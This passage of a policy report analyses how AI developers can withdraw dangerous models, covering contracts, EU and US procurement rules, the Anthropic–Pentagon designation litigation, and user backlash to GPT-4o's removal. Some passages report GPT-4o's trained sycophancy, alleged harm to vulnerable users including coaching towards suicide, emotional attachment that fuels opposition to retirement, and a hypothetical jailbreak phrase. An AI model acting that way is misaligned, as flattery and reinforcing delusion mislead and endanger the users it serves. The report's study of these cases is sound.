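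The reply is strongest against a developer that released the model knowing of the danger. It is less convincing if attackers found a method that careful testers had missed, since a company can create a risk without being careless. But even a careful developer could lose. A manufacturer that recalls a faulty product normally pays for repairs or refunds whether or not it was careless, and that seems a fair rule for models too. Under that rule, the developer would refund payment for the service it could no longer supply, but it would not owe the customer's lost profits.

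### An illustrative claim

In this example, which uses invented figures, a customer has paid a developer $12 million over the past year, including $4 million for service it has not yet used. Of that $4 million, $1.2 million was for provisioned throughput on one model for the next three months, and $2.8 million was for credits that work with any model. The developer permanently withdraws the model because it is dangerous. The customer spends $1.5 million more than it had planned on a replacement and loses $20 million in profits. The contract caps damages at the past 12 months' fees.

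| Position under the contract | Losses that count | What the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal excused, no refund clause | None | Nothing |
| Withdrawal excused, refund for unusable capacity | Reserved capacity | $1.2 million |
| Breach; lost profits and substitute costs excluded | Reserved capacity | $1.2 million |
| Breach; only lost profits excluded | Reserved capacity and replacement | $2.7 million |
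| Breach; no exclusions, but the cap applies | All $22.7 million, reduced to the cap | $12 million |
| Breach; neither exclusions nor a cap | All losses | $22.7 million |

In this example, the exclusion of lost profits protects the developer more than the cap does. While the exclusion applies, the claim stays well below $12 million. A developer that negotiates only over the size of the cap could give up the more valuable protection.

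The customer still has $2.8 million in credits, which it can spend on the developer's other models. If it leaves and the contract entitles it to a refund of those credits, the developer owes more. Whether refunds count towards the liability cap depends on the wording. Anthropic's clause limits liability for "damages", so a refund promised elsewhere in a negotiated contract might fall outside it, whereas OpenAI's clause limits each party's "total liability".

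Lost sales would probably cost a large developer much more than a claim like this. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. Assuming one model brought in a third of that, withdrawing it would put about $62 million in sales at risk each day. The $2.7 million claim equals little more than an hour of those sales, and a claim at the $12 million cap equals less than five hours.

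A 19-day withdrawal would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in sales if no customer switched to another of its models, or about $600 million if customers moved half their spending to its other models. More than 400 customers would have to win $2.7 million each in damages to match the larger figure. But if many large customers have negotiated the removal of the clause that excludes lost profits, each could recover up to a year's fees, and together their claims could exceed several months of lost sales.

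### What European banks have to obtain

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates how banks, insurers and other financial firms buy technology, so a bank cannot simply accept a developer's standard terms and rely on getting a refund. DORA's strictest contract rules cover services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. These rules might cover a model that helps screen payments for fraud, but probably not one that drafts marketing emails.

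Article 28 requires the bank to have an exit strategy for such a service. According to a template by the compliance firm Orbiq, the strategy has to cover a supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract. The bank must identify alternatives, write a transition plan and test it sufficiently. It must also be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients.

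Article 30 requires the contract to include a "mandatory adequate transition period" (text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*). The provider must keep supplying the service during that period while the bank moves to another supplier or brings the work in-house. The law sets no fixed length, because the time needed depends on how complex the service is.

Under the public terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI, the customer loses its right to use the service as soon as the contract ends, with no transition period. A bank that wants to use either company's models for a critical function therefore has to negotiate one, typically in a financial-services addendum to the main contract. These addenda are seldom public.

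A transition period could conflict with an emergency withdrawal, depending on how the addendum describes the service. If the developer promised "summaries of suspicious payments", it can withdraw one model and keep supplying summaries from a safer one. If it promised a named snapshot for six months after termination, it would have to break the promise or keep a dangerous model running. Tokmakov has a different reason for recommending that customers define a service by its function: if the contract names a model that becomes illegal to supply, the provider may owe them nothing.

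The developer might have no safe substitute, so the addendum should also provide for a complete stop. It could apply the transition period to ordinary retirements and terminations, and separately require the developer to offer a substitute and pay refunds after an emergency withdrawal. A supervisor might question that arrangement, since the bank would be accepting a possible gap in a critical service. The bank could answer better if it had already tested another supplier's model. FinTech Global's *DORA compliance* similarly notes that an exit clause may leave a bank legally free to leave a supplier but unable to do so in practice.

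Another EU law, the Data Act, gives customers outside finance some help when they switch cloud providers. The law firm DLA Piper says the transition normally lasts up to 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and that the provider must maintain business continuity during the transition. If the hospital supplier left a cloud company after losing a model, it could use these rules to keep its other services running while it moved, but they would be a weak basis for demanding the dangerous model back.

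## Government and defence contracts

European banks get their transition periods from regulation, while the US government writes similar protections into its own contracts, on terms that few commercial customers could negotiate. If a developer withdrew a model from all customers at once, its legal position would probably be weakest against federal agencies. It would also be unable to switch the model off on some military networks.

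### The duty to keep performing

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which provides standard clauses for each contract. Clause 52.233-1, for contracts in general, and clause 52.212-4, for commercial products and services, both require a supplier that disagrees with an agency to keep working until the dispute is resolved. A notice on govinfo, the government's publishing site, quotes the duty in 52.233-1 to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract". The supplier can bring a claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract, but it must follow the officer's decision while it appeals.

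A developer that cut off an agency against the agency's wishes would break this duty as well as any promise about the model itself. The agency could end the contract for cause, claim the extra cost of a replacement, and record the failure where other agencies look when choosing suppliers.

The commercial clause excuses a supplier's failure if the cause was beyond its control and not its fault, such as an act of the government. An order like the export control directive of June 2026 should therefore qualify. A danger that the developer finds in its own model is a weaker excuse, as it is under commercial contracts.

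The government, unlike the supplier, may end a contract for its own convenience at any time. It must pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the profit the supplier expected to make on the rest. An agency that agrees with the developer about a danger can therefore drop the model the same day. The rules become an obstacle only if the agency disagrees, or if nobody with the authority to decide can be reached.

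### The GSA's limits on suspension

The General Services Administration (GSA) goes further in the contracts it manages. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) adds terms to the supplier's standard agreement and gives them priority over it. Under one of these terms, even a supplier that believes the agency has broken the agreement "shall not unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights except as the contract allows.

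The scope of the exception is unclear. The same clause makes the supplier's agreement part of the contract, so Anthropic could argue that the contract allows suspension under its commercial suspension clause. The government would answer that this reading defeats the rule, since most software companies reserve a right to suspend. The government probably has the better argument about standard terms that nobody discussed.

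A suspension right is much safer if GSA has knowingly approved it, as it has the "Security Emergency" clause in the government version of OpenAI's agreement. However, that clause hardly covers a model that only attackers could misuse.

A developer also has to secure the right to withdraw a model before it signs the contract. After GSA awards a contract, the supplier can revise its terms on its own only if the change is not material. GSA treats any change that lowers the overall level of service as material, and both sides must sign it. An emergency withdrawal clause that a developer later added to its public terms would therefore not apply to its existing federal contracts.

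These rules can also create problems for companies that build products on AI models and sell them to the government. Suppose the hospital software firm sells its program to veterans' hospitals under a GSA contract. The firm has promised the government continued service, but its own supplier hasn't promised to keep any particular model available. If Anthropic withdrew the model, the firm could keep its federal contract only by connecting a replacement quickly, and the hospitals could hold it responsible for any interruption.

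### A clause for AI

GSA has been drafting a separate clause for AI. The first version, published in March 2026, would have taken precedence over every other contract term about AI, including the seller's commercial licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

After objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. The law firm PilieroMazza says it applies only to GSA contracts under which a large language model processes government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports two changes that could matter after a withdrawal. The new version caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

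The second change would give a developer that had withdrawn a model some time to offer a substitute before losing the contract. It would help less if the agency insisted on the original model. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

The Pentagon can avoid many of these rules by using "other transactions", agreements that Congress has exempted from most procurement law so that the military can work with companies that dislike ordinary contracts. Anthropic's two-year agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million, was one. A developer has more room to negotiate a right to withdraw its model in such an agreement, but it must persuade a customer that may see that right as a threat.

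### Networks the developer cannot reach

Procurement rules matter most when the supplier is able to stop the service. On the military systems that run Claude, Anthropic is not.

Since March 2025, the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work. It accesses them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) takes most of the following details from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not rebut the declaration.

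| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards while the model runs | Detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene |
| Limits on use | Contract and technical safeguards | Contract; Anthropic cannot enforce it technically |
| Who can shut the model down | Anthropic, on the platforms it operates | The Pentagon and the companies that run the model for it |
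| How a new version arrives | Anthropic releases it | Cloud companies and the Pentagon test it, and the Pentagon approves it |

Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot fix the model with an update as a software company might. It has to train a replacement, which must go through testing before anyone may use it.

If Anthropic discovered a serious flaw in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon, share its evidence and offer a safer model, but only the Pentagon and its contractors could act on the warning. Until they did, Anthropic could not truthfully announce that it had withdrawn the model everywhere.

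The government has good reasons to want this separation. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the agency to fix this. A safeguard that blocks questions about diseases from the public can also block them from epidemiologists, so agencies with specialised work ask for models over which the supplier has fewer controls.

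The government can quickly remove a model from its own systems when it wants to. On Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The General Services Administration suspended the models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But the order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Although some of that time was probably allowed out of caution, the long deadline suggests that even a willing military customer could struggle to replace a model within days.

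### Azure Government

Civilian and military agencies can also buy models through Azure Government, Microsoft's separate cloud for the US public sector. Microsoft says this cloud typically supports one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new version arrives. Commercial customers on the most widely available kind of deployment can usually test a replacement for about 90 days.

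Azure Government also offers few models. In May 2026, Microsoft listed five language models and three embedding models. If a flaw affected the only available version of a model, an agency would have to move to a different model, which its staff might never have tested. Microsoft's general policy lets it retire models in an emergency and states no exception for government clouds.

The government cloud can also keep a model for months after its developer has retired it. In its May schedule, Microsoft recommended GPT-4.1 to agencies that were about to lose GPT-4o in October 2026, and listed 14 October 2027 as GPT-4.1's retirement date. OpenAI will remove GPT-4.1 from its own API on 14 January 2027. An agency that followed Microsoft's advice could therefore use the model for nine months after OpenAI stopped selling it directly, and any warning about the model would have to come through Microsoft.

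### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits on how Claude could be used. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible.

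The Pentagon came to see these limits as a form of control over its operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as the software company Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

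Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". He also warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's term. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He also said the Pentagon could use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions. The 1950 law lets the government direct private production towards national defence.

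The two threats conflict, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The Defense Production Act may be the more serious threat for a developer considering a withdrawal, because a successful order would force the developer to keep supplying its product, whereas a supply chain designation removes it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, shortly after Trump's order, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so the ban, read literally, would have forced them to stop selling Claude to anyone. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it.

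Both announcements also required Anthropic to keep working with the government temporarily, even though the government had called it a national security risk and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

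Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, Michael told Amodei by email that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. They did not reach one, and Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the designation.

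### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The results differed largely because the laws define "supply chain risk" differently.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
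| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Whether motive matters | Yes; the law targets covert, hostile acts | No |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government first argued that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic filed its evidence, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". The court found no evidence that Anthropic planned any such thing. The Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to install it, and the government accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other company's model.

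The court concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. It also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond and had not shown that it seriously considered milder measures. The ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the court stressed that the military may choose its suppliers and lawfully end contracts. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

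The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss for one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

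Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority saw the risk in the military's need for future models, so it did not help Anthropic that the company could not interfere with the current one. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

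The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. MLex reported in *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) that the government had taken a similar position. Anthropic can therefore win one case and still have its products excluded under the other law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, Congress did not mean the statute to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being treated as a security threat.

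### What the ruling means for a safety withdrawal

The dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, not about a clause allowing Anthropic to withdraw it, but the majority's reasoning could also apply to such a clause. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that someone manipulates a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. A developer that switched off a dangerous model would deny its function, and the developer's good intentions would not matter.

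A developer could answer that a right written openly into a contract is different from manipulation. The dissent supports this argument, but the majority accepted a designation that rested partly on Anthropic's open refusal to change its terms. A stronger argument may be that the law permits but does not require the Pentagon to exclude a supplier. The Pentagon buys from many software companies that can stop or alter their products. Whether a withdrawal clause causes trouble will therefore depend on how much the officials in office at the time trust the company.

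The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling makes more conduct count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. That uncertainty alone could lead a cautious lawyer to drop a withdrawal clause from a defence contract to avoid giving the Pentagon a reason to worry.

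On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that it conflicts with earlier rulings, including the one in California, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. The majority had treated any failure to give notice as harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not change the secretary's mind.

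The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026) argued on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The broad reading of the law stands until the full court takes the case.

### OpenAI's agreement

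OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. According to the account it published at the time, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but set limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety systems around them, and keep employees with security clearances involved. It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

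On that description, OpenAI kept more practical control over its military models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs the safety systems can at least tighten a filter when it finds a new danger. But a right to end the contract if the government breaks its terms would not let the company withdraw a model when the government has kept to them.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press. He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the controls work.

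The comparison also makes the appeals court's reasoning seem harder to defend. OpenAI trains new versions of its models just as Anthropic does, and could shape their behaviour in the same way. If the power to influence a model is a security risk whatever the supplier's motive, OpenAI poses that risk too. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's term, which suggests that the Pentagon will tolerate a supplier's technical influence if it trusts the supplier not to use it against the Pentagon.

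### Who should be able to stop a military model

A military customer may refuse to leave a supplier with the power to stop a model without its consent, and its reasons are serious.

Soldiers may depend on software when losing it would cost lives, and a commander cannot pause an operation to test a substitute. A developer that disapproved of a war could also describe its objection as a safety concern, and officials might be unable to check the technical evidence within hours. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argued that the California court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation but agreed that Claude raised real concerns about the supplier's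 reliability.

There is also a democratic argument that elected leaders and the officers under them, unlike a company's executives, are accountable for military decisions. Anthropic has accepted much of this argument. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The developer can argue that it should be able to withdraw a model because it trained the model, sees how it fails for thousands of other customers, and will often learn of a flaw first. Amodei made a similar point during the negotiations, writing that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding how its models behave, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A flaw might threaten the military itself, for example if attackers found a phrase that made the model ignore its instructions. If the contract prevented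 a withdrawal, soldiers could be left using a model that the developer had already withdrawn for everyone else.

A military exemption also leaves a copy of the dangerous weights that someone could steal, and the government could use the model in a way that makes the danger worse. The government already has strong protection against a supplier it distrusts, because it can test each model, refuse new versions and end the contract for its own convenience.

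The strength of both arguments depends on the network. Outsiders cannot sign up and send prompts on an isolated military system, so a model that is dangerous mainly because attackers could misuse it poses much less of a threat there. The developer has little need for a switch on such a system, and Anthropic does not have one. The remaining dangers, such as a model that acts unreliably or that an insider could abuse, fall largely on the military, which therefore has strong reason to act on a credible warning. It seems reasonable to leave the final decision with the customer, provided the developer can quickly warn someone with the authority to act.

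The conflict is greater for agencies that use models on ordinary government clouds. Attackers can reach a tax office or a veterans' hospital more easily than a classified network, and a short interruption there is less likely to cause deaths than one during a battle. The developer's case for immediate withdrawal is therefore strongest for these customers, but they are also the ones whose GSA contracts may require express consent to a reduction in service.

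The government sometimes wants a model withdrawn. In June it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove one it considered dangerous, so it evidently wants suppliers to be able to withdraw models quickly when it asks. The disagreement is over whether they may also do so on their own judgement. A developer that cannot accept the government's position can decline the contract, but this is much easier before the model is in use. When Anthropic and the Pentagon parted, the government expected the company to keep providing its services for another six months.

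## User attachment and the removal of GPT-4o

People who use ChatGPT at home lack the Pentagon's power to negotiate a clause that keeps a particular model available. But in August 2025 they persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o the day after the company removed it. Any developer that withdraws a popular model may face similar pressure, even if its contracts allow the withdrawal.

### One day without GPT-4o

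GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from the app. OpenAI gave no notice, as Willison (2025) recorded in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. When users reopened old GPT-4o conversations, GPT-5 answered. The older models remained available in the API, so other companies' software that used them kept working.

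OpenAI wanted to simplify ChatGPT, which had offered a long menu of confusingly named models. GPT-5 was supposed to choose automatically how to answer each question. Many users objected at once. Some had built working routines around the old models, while others felt a personal loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression.

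Around noon in California on Friday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, and that OpenAI would monitor usage to decide how long to keep it. The model did not return for free users, but on 12 August Altman announced that it was available again to all paying users and that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

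Altman wrote that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much users valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called it an oversight to remove the model without offering anything in the interim, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry*. Turley promised in an interview with The Verge that OpenAI would warn users before retiring GPT-4o, "just like we do in the API" (*ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

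### A popular model with a safety problem

GPT-4o, which users fought to keep, also had a reputation for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, traces this partly to how OpenAI trained the model. Researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' choices. People often prefer agreement and praise, so this method can reward flattery.

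In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that users began baiting it into absurd compliments. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and went back to a version from March. This withdrawal was much easier than the one in August because users hadn't had the flattering version long enough to rely on it, many were laughing at it, and they already knew the replacement. But To Vima reports that the March version was still sycophantic. Restoring an older version removes a bad update quickly, but it fixes the fault only to the extent that the older version doesn't share it.

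A week before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of "delusion or emotional dependency". By February 2026, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company. They involved ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns, and at least one who had killed another person. In a suit filed that January, a bereaved mother alleged that GPT-4o had coached her son towards suicide.

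These are allegations, and the available figures cannot show how much more harmful GPT-4o was than other models. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, says most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it has collected involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for more than a year, so it would appear in many of those cases even if it were no worse than other models.

Other users believe that the model saved them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. To Vima suggests that the affection and the harm both came from the model's humanlike tendency to build emotional connections by mirroring and encouraging people. If so, OpenAI could not easily have removed the danger without losing some of what devoted users valued.

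*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. A developer trains the model on answers people like, some of those people become attached, and they campaign to keep it, even if the model has no plan to protect itself. People the model has harmed may be less able to campaign, or may not yet realise that it harmed them.

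OpenAI tried a milder measure before it removed GPT-4o again. In September 2025 it began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Turley said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that the system chose the model for each message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This kept GPT-4o available for ordinary conversations while removing it from those where a mistake could do the most harm.

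Users also protested against this switching. In Wu's collection of posts, 5,746 opposed it or other changes to the model's behavior, about half as many as asked OpenAI to restore or keep the model. People who turned to GPT-4o for comfort lost it in the conversations that mattered most to them. A partial restriction may therefore be safer than leaving a model unchanged, but it may still provoke a backlash.

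### What the protesters had lost

Many of the protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. Three studies examined what they and other unhappy users wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) and *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) cover the first days of the protest, while Wu followed it for eight months.

| Study | Sample | Emotional attachment | Loss of a working tool |
|---|---|---|---|
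| Lai | 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts, 6–14 August 2025 | 27% of posts | 13% of posts |
| Naito | 150 posts, mostly on X, 8–9 August 2025 | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts | 5% of Japanese posts and 13% of English posts, on habits or performance |
| Wu | 61,846 posts on X from 6,270 accounts, August 2025 to March 2026 | 37% of posts that gave a reason cited trust or a relationship | 11% of posts that gave a reason cited personal support or a history of working together |

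The percentages are not directly comparable, because each study sorted posts differently. Two researchers read all the posts in Lai's sample and could put one post in several categories, so 6% of posts count as both attachment and dependence on a tool. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the categories. Naito and an AI model each assigned every post to a single category. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, for the main sorting.

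In all three studies, users expressed attachment more often than they described losing a tool, but the two overlapped. One person in Lai's sample described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its removal without notice as a huge blow. In Wu's sample, 63% of the posts about personal support or working together also mentioned trust or a relationship.

Many users objected to how OpenAI acted as much as to losing GPT-4o. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", although there were only 31 of those. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not significantly more likely to use the language of grief.

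Wu found a similar pattern. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects, while 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on just 200 posts and has not yet done the same for demands, so small differences mean little. But far fewer posts asked for compensation than for either of the other two, so a refund, the usual remedy in a contract, would have satisfied few of these people.

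None of the studies shows how common attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Lai and Wu collected only posts with the campaign's hashtag, which people who welcomed GPT-5 had little reason to use. The average account in Wu's sample posted about ten times. The studies are good evidence of what the campaign was about, but a small, determined group could have written many of the posts.

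### The Replika update of 2023

An earlier case shows that users can react this way even when a company changes a product in response to a safety concern. Many subscribers to Replika, an AI companion app, treat their companion as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere without warning them, so companions that had flirted back now asked to change the subject.

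*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), a study led by a Harvard Business School researcher, compares Reddit posts from before and after the update. It covers 12,793 posts from January and February 2023.

| Posts in Replika communities | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
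| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update. However, the posts come from people who chose to write, and the software that labelled their emotions made mistakes. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that it had classed as sad and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. Few posts were about mental health, but those that described real distress are a reason for a company to have help ready.

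On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had signed up before February return to their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. They asked some participants to imagine that an update had made their companion cold and distant. Those participants rated their mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, or 39 if the company let them restore the old version. Participants who imagined an unchanged companion rated theirs at 8.

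Letting people return to the old version therefore helped but did not undo the loss, and a developer cannot offer this when the old version is the dangerous one. Restoring GPT-4o may also have made its second removal harder for some users. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities for AI companions, found that users who think a change is reversible can get stuck trying to fix it, while those who end the relationship themselves show a greater sense of closure.

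### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. To Vima put the number in the hundreds of thousands.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying customers had access, and they had to select the model from a submenu in each new chat. If one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Altman had said that usage would decide how long GPT-4o lasted, but OpenAI also controlled how easy the model was to find.

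The second removal differed from the first in several ways:

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Public explanation | GPT-5 would replace the older models | Few people still used GPT-4o, and newer models had absorbed what its users liked |
| Replacement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone |
| Support for upset users | None reported | A help page and a pointer to crisis support |
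| Result | OpenAI restored the model for paying users | The retirement held |

OpenAI also said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model and some preferred its conversational style and warmth. The company said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some people.

OpenAI's public explanation left out a reason that its officials gave privately. The Wall Street Journal, citing people it described as briefed on the decision, reported that officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. An attached user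 could easily take that as contempt, and it was no substitute for a calm official account of the evidence.

The help page, *What to expect when models change*, told users that their past conversations could carry over to newer models, and that a change might be upsetting if a model had helped them through "stressful moments". It directed anyone who needed more support to resources including crisis support within ChatGPT. This was more help than users got in August, but someone who distrusted the new model might not want comfort from it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that no company had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

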